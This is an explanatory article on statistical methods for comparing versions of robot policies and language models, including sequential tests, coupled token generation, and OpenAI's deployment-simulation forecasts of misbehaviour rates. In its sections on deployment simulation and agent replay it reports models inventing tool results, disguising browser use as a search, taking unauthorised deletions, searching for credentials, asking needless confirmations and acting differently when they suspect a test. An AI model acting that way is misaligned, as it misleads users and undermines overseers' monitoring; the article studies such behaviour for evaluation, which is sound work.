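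*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed to rank several robot policies. It also divides up a total error allowance, but when a comparison is settled, its share goes to the remaining ones. With three comparisons and a 5% total, each could start with 1.67%. When one is settled, the other two have 2.5% each, and the last one gets the full 5%. Users can give larger starting shares to comparisons that a simulator suggests will be easy. A bad guess wastes trials but does not invalidate the result, as long as users fix the scheme before collecting any data. On physical robots, the method needed up to 50% fewer trials than earlier methods with similar guarantees. The same way of dividing and passing on the allowance would work for testing a list of contexts.

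### Giving both versions the same luck

A developer can make both versions share the same noise instead of averaging it out. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. The sampler adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. Each token is therefore picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers at each position in the reply.

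Two identical models then write identical replies. With separate random numbers they would often differ, and one might answer more questions correctly by luck. Coupling does not change how either model behaves on average, so it leaves the expected difference between their scores the same. It changes the variance of that difference:

variance with coupling = variance without coupling − 2 × covariance,

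where the covariance measures how far the two models tend to succeed and fail together when they share random numbers.

In the best case, coupling makes the new version fail wherever the old one does. Suppose it also fails in another 5% of rollouts. All the disagreements then go the same way, and six of them are enough for significance in a two-sided McNemar test, since six fair coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. About 160 pairs of rollouts give an 80% chance of seeing at least six disagreements. Without coupling, the same chance of detecting the difference would take 435 rollouts of each version.

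Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling two Llama models of different sizes cut the number of samples needed by 40% on computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and was almost zero for very different ones. The method suits updates because the old and new versions are often similar and usually have the same set of tokens, which the method requires. It takes no extra computation, but the developer needs access to next-token probabilities.

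Coupling can affect rankings when people or models judge which of two replies is better, because it makes similar models tie more often. A Llama model and a compressed copy of it shared first place among six models when the models used separate random numbers, but the original ranked first alone under coupling.

Shared random numbers are much less informative once two runs diverge. In the starting state of the small gridworld, a shared number between 0.4 and 0.7 makes the old version move forward and the new one turn right. The update caused that difference, since both versions were in the same state and used the same random number. From then on, the agents are in different states, so the next shared number may lead them to different actions even if the update did not change the policy in either state.

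The same thing happens in text. If the new version adds a word near the beginning, every later random number applies to a different place in the sentence. A tester who compares the two finished replies may find dozens of differences that all follow from that one word. To find out whether the versions also differ later on, the tester has to give both the same preceding text again, as the Qwen team did in its study of mathematical reasoning.

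The point where two coupled runs diverge shows that the probabilities differ, but not by how much. An update that moves a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 will separate the runs 2% of the time, and the resulting replies may look completely different. Unless the server's calculations are repeatable, a rounding error can also separate the runs without any update. Coupled runs therefore need to be repeated with new random numbers to show how often the versions diverge and what usually follows.

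### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

If testers check an ordinary significance test as results arrive and stop once the difference looks significant, every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If they keep checking for long enough, they will eventually get a significant result even if the two versions are identical. When each trial takes a lot of time or money and testers want to be able to stop early, they can use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks.

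Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a statistical test called STEP for robot tasks that end in either success or failure. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the 5% error allowance evenly over them. Before the first trial, it computes which combinations of successes would justify stopping after each trial.

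In one test, a robot tried to fold a towel using two policies saved at different stages of the same training run. The earlier policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum set in advance, to conclude that the later one was better. Two other policies, which had to put a carrot on a plate, succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and STEP reached no decision. A fixed test would need nearly 500 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

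N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Binary Success*, also handles partial success, such as a robot that completes 90% of a task. It keeps a running total X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the total:

new X = old X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)),

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much is at stake on that pair, and the method has to choose it before seeing the result. The test declares the new policy better if X reaches 20.

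With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins are enough to reach 20 if there are no losses, and ten are enough if there is one. If the new policy is no better, X cannot grow on average. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check after every trial and still raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials.

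These tests assume that the tester draws every trial at random from the same set of situations. A search for differences breaks this assumption, because the tester uses earlier results to decide where to look next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting idea to this case. At each step, the tester picks a group of cases where the system might do badly, draws one at random and bets that the system's average score on that group is below a set threshold. The method controls the false-alarm rate whatever order the tester chooses, and some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

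The method tests one system against a threshold, so comparing two versions would mean betting on the difference between them. It also cannot estimate average performance, because the tester seeks out difficult cases. A test that finds no failures proves little if the tester is bad at finding them.

### Testing for any change in the outputs

Success rates do not reveal changes in behaviour that leave success unaffected. A **two-sample test** can detect such changes by checking whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses one to detect changes in models that companies run on their own servers. The method sends the same prompt many times and records the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens, because these can vary between identical requests, as they did for GPT-4.1. It averages each token's values in the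 two sets and measures how far apart the averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles the results between the sets and counts how often the distance is larger than the original.

*You've Changed* (2025) scores each piece of text on features of its language and compares the two versions' scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old version's replies and 50% of the new version's score below some value, the gap there is 0.2. With 100 replies from each version, chance produces a largest gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.2 would count as a change.

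These tests are good at detecting unannounced updates. They are less useful to a developer who knows the model was updated, because nearly any update to a model's weights changes its probabilities slightly, and a test with enough samples will detect that. They also don't show whether the new outputs are worse. The developer could run such a test in each of many contexts to find where the outputs changed most, but would again need to allow for selection and multiple comparisons.

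### Five implementations of one training method

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used differential testing to compare five popular software libraries that implement PPO, the training method mentioned earlier. They gave the libraries the same settings and trained agents on 56 Atari games. Because training involves randomness, the same settings can produce a good agent in one run and a bad one in the next, so they trained five agents for every combination of library and game, 1,400 in all.

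To measure the uncertainty, they used a **stratified bootstrap**. For each game, they drew five scores at random from the five agents' scores, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. They combined the draws from all 56 games into one result and repeated the process many times. The middle 95% of these results form the confidence interval. Drawing separately within each game keeps every game equally represented, and using many games makes up for having only five agents in each.

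With three of the libraries, half of the agents beat a professional human tester's score, while with the other two, fewer than 15% did. The three better libraries did not differ significantly overall, but they did in nine individual games.

Hundal and colleagues tested each of 56 games at a 5% threshold and do not mention correcting for multiple tests. If the three libraries were equivalent, about three games would pass that threshold by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, four of the nine games that passed remain significant: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull.

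The researchers also found the cause of some differences by reading the code. One library let each game run longer than the other two did. Its agents averaged about 2.1 million points in Atlantis, compared with 0.9 million for the others. With the same time limit, its average fell to 0.85 million and the difference was no longer significant. The same correction removed the differences in Double Dunk and Tennis, but six games still differed. In Chopper Command, the library's agents averaged about 900 points, while the others averaged more than 5,500.

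The study compared training procedures, not two fixed policies. Its five agents per game show how much training outcomes vary, so its results indicate which library tends to produce better agents. They do not show that a particular agent from one library is better than one from another. A developer choosing between two finished versions should run those two versions many more times, because training more agents would not help.

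## Which contexts the updated policy will meet

More rollouts make a comparison more precise, but only for the starting contexts the tester chose. Editing an ordinary program rarely changes the inputs people give it, but a policy's actions partly determine its later contexts, so an updated policy can reach situations that were never recorded with the old version.

### A bridge the old version never crossed

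Suppose a river separates the agent from the goal in a gridworld. The old version always walks round the end of the river and arrives in 12 steps. The updated version turns off at the third square, crosses a bridge and arrives in 6. Just beyond the bridge, it walks through a lava square that it could have avoided without extra steps. Each step costs 0.1 and the lava costs 3, so the undiscounted return falls from −1.2 to −3.6.

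An engineer with 100 recorded runs of the old version has 1,200 states to test. The two versions choose different actions in 100 of them, all on the same square, the fork where the new version leaves the old version's route. The comparison doesn't reveal the lava because the recordings contain nothing from beyond the bridge.

Estimating the value of the turn doesn't reveal the problem either. If the old version would have walked on safely from the bridge, its advantage for turning off is +0.6, so the one visible disagreement looks like an improvement. The true change is a loss of 2.4, but the performance difference lemma gives this figure only if the sum includes the states beyond the bridge.

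Research on imitation learning, in which a student policy learns to copy a teacher's recorded actions, gives a limit on how much damage this can do. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) states the standard result. If the student makes mistakes in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, its total cost over T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to

T² × ε,

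where a single step costs at most 1. Each of the T steps is a chance to leave the teacher's route, and each departure can spoil up to T steps. The same reasoning covers an update, with the old version as the teacher. Suppose the versions disagree in 0.1% of recorded states and a run lasts 100 steps. If every disagreement affected only its own step, the expected loss would be at most 0.1, but the bound allows a loss of 10.

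The loss can grow this fast because, as *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) explains, early errors take the student into states the teacher rarely demonstrated, where further errors are even more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this change in visited states covariate shift and presents a remedy, DAgger, which lets the student act, asks the teacher what to do in the states the student reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. A tester can borrow the idea by running the new version and checking what the old version would have done in each state the new version reaches.

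A chatbot's behaviour also affects which contexts it meets later. If an updated version starts asking users about their symptoms before giving medical advice, its later contexts will contain detailed answers that users never gave the old version.

### Four sources of contexts

Each way of collecting contexts leaves something out. On the board with the river, the choices are:

| Source of contexts | What the tester sees | What the tester misses |
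|---|---|---|
| Runs of the old version | The disagreement at the fork | Everything beyond the bridge |
| Runs of the new version | The fork, the bridge and the lava | The long way round, which the new version no longer uses |
| Runs of both in turn | Both routes | Squares that neither version visits |
| Contexts made by hand | Any situation the tester thinks of, such as a flooded bridge | Situations nobody thought of, and how often any of them occur |

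Recordings of the old version are the easiest source of contexts to obtain, because they already exist and collecting them carries no further risk. Runs of the new version need a simulator or a real-world trial, where the lava may do damage. They can also miss a regression on the route the agent no longer takes. If the bridge closes, the agent will have to walk round the river again, and the update may have damaged its behaviour there.

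Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS collects contexts from both agents in turn. This is probably the best choice if a good simulator exists. For a chatbot, the simulator would have to model the chatbot's users.

Language models may also behave differently in hand-made test contexts than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the two for agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An update might therefore change how a model interprets a test without changing how it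 treats users, and the tester would report a regression that does not occur in real use.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for comparing versions on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. Keep each conversation up to that message, which makes up the **prefix**, and delete the rest.
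2. Have the new version write the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live service.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or newly found, and have a language model apply it. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new version.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new version, and compare the results with the forecasts.

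This is differential testing with the old version's conversations as inputs. It compares rates of misbehaviour instead of listing every difference, so nobody has to judge which changes in wording are harmless. The last step is unusual and valuable because the developer commits to numbers that could turn out to be wrong in real use.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which used the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking models. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

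The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work.

### Twelve directions out of thirteen

The researchers compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content over three updates, or 27 changes in all. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

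The two methods gave different verdicts in five of the 13 cases, and deployment simulation was right in all five. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so this is good but not overwhelming evidence. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No version had failed on any of the extremist-content prompts, so they couldn't show a change.

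For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing for both.

The forecasts also gave actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

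| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. It predicted that one serious behaviour would become three times as common, and it did.

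In **calculator hacking**, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before that release. But their forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it more than tripled.

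### No better overall than assuming nothing changed

The researchers had stated in advance that deployment simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat a much simpler method, which assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than that method for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a prediction of no change is hard to beat. Deployment simulation was closer than that prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

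The 8 out of 11 is less impressive than it looks, because the behaviours that changed most are the ones for which a prediction of "no change" is least accurate. The developer also doesn't know before release which behaviours belong in that group. Even so, a developer most needs to know about large changes, and a method that always predicts no change will miss all of them.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three of the models. Much of that correlation comes from some behaviours being a hundred times as common as others in every version. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

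Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the real rates. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors that had favoured their method. The corrections raised the p-value for the method's advantage over challenging prompts in estimating rates from 0.006 to 0.047. For the original March forecasts, it was 0.13. They say that the 0.047 figure should not count as confirmation.

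### Old conversations or an unrealistic replay

A forecast made by replaying old conversations can fail because people hold different conversations with the new version, or because the replay differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on those from GPT-5.2.

Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate of some misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes recorded with GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) for its real rate in use. Then

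r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error. The first bracket is the error from using old conversations, since only the prefixes differ. The second bracket is the error from the replay environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. It is in effect an A/A comparison between a version and a replay of itself. The two errors can cancel. If old prefixes double the apparent rate and the replay halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

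The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Old conversations therefore explain at most a small part of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this mismatch.

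So the shift in contexts did less harm here than the bridge example might suggest. One likely reason is that successive models in the same series serve much the same people with much the same tools, and few conversations develop in ways they could not have with the old version. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work equally well for a model with substantially new abilities.

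Contexts also change without an update. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though OpenAI also adjusted system prompts during those weeks. The researchers conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

Running both versions in the same simulation avoids some of the replay error, because a fault that affects both equally cancels out when they are compared. OpenAI took this approach in its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6. The final check, validating the forecasts, can easily lapse. The card reports that OpenAI could no longer validate its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly because it had changed the simulation so much since making them.

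### One reply at a time

Deployment simulation replaces a single reply in a conversation. It can therefore show that the new version responds differently at that point, but not how the conversation would continue. The prefixes come from every stage of a conversation, but the old version wrote the earlier replies in them.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several replies did not noticeably improve their estimates. That is reassuring for behaviours that a grader can recognise in one reply, but less so for gradual harms like the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

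Simulated users can extend a test further into the conversation. OpenAI's system cards describe mental-health tests in which another model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model writes, so the later contexts depend on the new version's replies. However, the simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

### Replaying work with tools

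A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Rebuilding all the systems it used is often impractical, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to produce the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

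- the original record of the task, so that an identical tool call could get an identical response;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real continuation of a task next to the simulated one and asked which was real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

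Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record is least useful when the new version takes a very different path from the old one. The simulator then has to generate situations that the record doesn't contain.

OpenAI has used the method on two later models. For GPT-5.6, it took prefixes from the work of both GPT-5.5 and an early version of GPT-5.6, then ran GPT-5.5 and the final GPT-5.6 on each one. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 would more often take severe unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without approval, and monitoring of internal use found an increase of similar size. This is the most direct evidence that the method works for agents, and it comes from mixed contexts.

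OpenAI (2026) compared the new GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 on 54,218 tasks. A monitor flagged severe actions by GPT-6 Astra in 34 cases and by GPT-5.6 in 73, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. At least one behaviour got worse despite the lower total, as GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

The same comparison raises doubt about how realistic the simulated tasks were. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned this, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to tasks where a model wrote that it might be in a test, though a model could suspect a test without writing so.

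Ordinary chat is easier to imitate. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants shared them in return for free use of ChatGPT. The researchers had newer models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

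The forecasts were rough but useful. In the main paper, they were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. Old contexts can also reveal new failures. The WildChat conversations exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although people wrote them before the behaviour existed.

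Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as inventing tool results, as for the other behaviours. WildChat has few agentic conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. In the main paper, hiding that reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misconduct from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

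### When nothing turns up

Suppose a tester replays n contexts and the new version never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p and the contexts are independent, the probability of this is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If failures occur independently at a small rate p, the chance of seeing none in n replies is about e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n replies can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/n. After 100 replies with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering that bound to 0.003% takes about 100,000 replies with no failures.

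This calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure and that the replies are independent. If the grader detects only half of the failures, 100,000 clean replies give a bound of 0.006%. If the replies are five from each of 20,000 conversations, and any conversation that fails does so in all five, there are only 20,000 independent samples and the bound is 0.015%.

Williams and colleagues calculated a more cautious bound when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. With about 700,000 real conversations, the simple rule would give a bound of 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit was certain to detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised the bound to 0.003%. The audit found nothing new. The evidence that it would detect ten cases is weak, because it comes mostly from the discovery of calculator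 hacking, which was fairly common.

A low upper bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures. In a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a rate of 0.003% means 3,000 failures a day. In the GPT-6 Astra comparison, none of the 54,218 tasks led to a flag at the highest severity, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. Even with a perfect monitor, that result rules out only rates above 0.0055%.

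The bound also applies only to the mix of contexts the tester sampled. For example, the engineer on the river board could find no lava in a million recordings of the old version and still know nothing about the far side of the bridge.

### Typical contexts and extreme ones

Deployment simulation samples typical contexts, while salient-contrast selection looks for extreme ones.

A representative sample can show how often something will happen and whether it is becoming more common. Extreme cases can be misleading about the trend, because behaviour in the hardest contexts can get worse while behaviour in general gets better. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on challenging prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. This is only indirect evidence against salient contrast, because OpenAI had selected those prompts for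 earlier models' failures rather than for differences between the two versions.

The case for testing extreme contexts is that random samples can miss rare failures and people have time to read only a small number of replies. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. Even much more common failures are hard for a person to find in a random sample. In the GPT-6 Astra comparison, someone who read 100 random pairs of replies would have had about an 18% chance of seeing at least one severe action by either model. Representative sampling at this scale therefore depends on automatic graders.

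Stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for rare risks, can combine the two approaches. The tester samples more from the contexts where problems are likely, then corrects the results for the oversampling. The tester could identify those contexts by checking where the two versions disagree.

Suppose the versions disagree strongly in 1% of recorded contexts, the new version misbehaves in 1% of those, and testers can judge 1,000 replies. A uniform sample would contain about ten of these contexts and probably no failures. If the testers instead take 500 replies from this group and 500 from the rest, they should find about five failures. Because the group makes up 1% of all contexts, its contribution to the overall failure rate is 5/500 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

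The other 500 replies will probably contain no failures, but by the 3/n rule that would show only that the failure rate in the remaining 99% of contexts is below about 0.6%. Those contexts could still produce sixty times as many failures as the tester found. A developer can use the failures in the first group to decide what to fix, but showing that the update is safe elsewhere would require a far larger sample of ordinary contexts.

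## From differing examples to a statement of what changed

Finding contexts where two versions differ gives testers a collection of examples, but a developer deciding whether to release an update usually needs a general statement of what changed, when the change appears and how often. In the online shop, customers no longer pay for delivery on orders of exactly 50, and the share of orders with that total gives the frequency. With a chatbot, the tester has to infer all of this from samples.

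Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish failure cases, which are individual examples, from failure modes, which are patterns that let someone predict the output from the input. Genuine examples can still lead people to the wrong pattern.

### Five hundred primes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. In Fortune, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...* (Confino, 2023) presented the GPT-4 result as a collapse in basic arithmetic.

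But all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by testing the models on 500 numbers that were not prime. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so the models could not use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these numbers prime too, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction.

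Suppose the March version answered "prime" 97.6% of the time whatever the number, and the June version did so 2.4% of the time. Their scores would be:

| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| June version | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

The behavioural difference was real and very large. "GPT-4 has become worse at recognising primes" fits the 500 examples, but so does "GPT-4 now tends to answer no", and only the second description correctly predicts what happens with composite numbers. Testing another 5,000 primes would not have distinguished between them. The tester needs contexts where the two descriptions predict different results.

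Chen and colleagues also noticed that the June version of GPT-4 had stopped reasoning step by step when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 821.2 characters to 3.8. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but doubted that it explained the scores. Even when the models wrote out their reasoning, they usually listed the possible factors without dividing the number by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, from its behaviour under a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability.

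The same paper's coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that an automatic judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. In June the model often put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt had asked for code only, and the judge rejected even correct code that had these marks. So the result does not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The change was still a regression for anyone whose software ran the output directly, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such changes can break products.

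### From paired answers to hypotheses

Language models can now draft descriptions like these automatically. Besides the fork-token test, Kempf and colleagues tried a form of model diffing that compares whole answers and needs no access to a model's internals:

1. **Collect pairs.** Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations.
2. **Extract differences.** A language model reads each pair and lists the differences, noting which version shows each property more strongly.
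3. **Group them.** The software replaces the versions' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It then clusters descriptions with similar meanings.
4. **Write hypotheses.** A language model summarises each cluster in one sentence, such as "gives short, concise answers". The hypothesis names whichever version most of the cluster's differences pointed to. If that majority is below 65%, the software drops the cluster.
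5. **Check them.** A judge, also a language model, sees a hypothesis and a pair of answers without knowing which version the hypothesis names. It picks the answer that fits better, or neither. The judge first filters out hypotheses that do not fit the original data, then tests the rest on 500 new prompts.

The last step gives two numbers for each hypothesis:

frequency = (pairs where the behaviour appears) / (all pairs),

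accuracy = (pairs where the named version shows it more) / (pairs where the behaviour appears).

Frequency measures how common the behaviour is, and accuracy measures how reliably it separates the versions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The researchers tried the method on a small Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice, and on two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of the hypotheses were:

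| Model | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | Uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful-advice hypothesis is plainly the one a developer most needs to see, yet it applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs. Earlier work combined the two numbers into a single score, which Kempf and colleagues show is equivalent to

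frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

That score is more than 20 times higher for "much shorter answers" than for "harmful advice". A developer who read only the top of such a list might learn that the update shortened the model's answers but miss that it also led the model to give harmful advice.

The 100% accuracy comes from 17 correct judgements out of 17, so the true accuracy could still be as low as about 84%. The 3.4% is a share of WildChat prompts, most of which give a model little opportunity to offer harmful advice. The risk may be much higher for somebody who asks how to invest their savings.

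For Gemini, the researchers checked the hypothesis about tables with a simple text search. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and the share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The developer now knows clearly what changed and how often, but not which requests now get a table.

Ordinary updates seem harder to describe than deliberate fine-tunes. The method's hypotheses averaged over 87% accuracy for the fine-tuned models but only 63.4% for the two Gemini releases.

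Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that passes both versions' answers through a third model and looks for features inside that model that are active more often on one version's answers. It was about as accurate as the first method, but its descriptions were more literal. For example, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the first method reported more tables, which are drawn with those characters. Such descriptions are easy to verify, but the developer has to work out what they mean.

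### Which descriptions to believe

A language model can find a pattern in almost any set of examples. Madras and colleagues measured the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of reported patterns that are false, for five methods in which an AI agent studies a model and reports patterns on its own judgement. One task was to find dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find prompts that make it draw cats of a particular colour. The false discovery rate was at least 40% for every method, and close to 100% for the worst. These agents studied one model at a time, but an agent comparing two versions can make the same mistake.

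The remedy is to spend half of the queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them with new samples. The test converts the evidence for each pattern into an e-value, which works like the betting total in N-SCORE: it stays at or below 1 on average if the pattern is false. Suppose the agent may report up to K patterns and the tester will tolerate a false discovery rate of α. The tester keeps the k patterns with the largest e-values, for the largest k where each of them is at least

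K / (k × α).

With K = 10 and α = 10%, a pattern that stands out alone needs an e-value of at least 100, but if five stand out, each needs only 20. This is more lenient than a Bonferroni correction because the tester accepts a few false claims in a long list.

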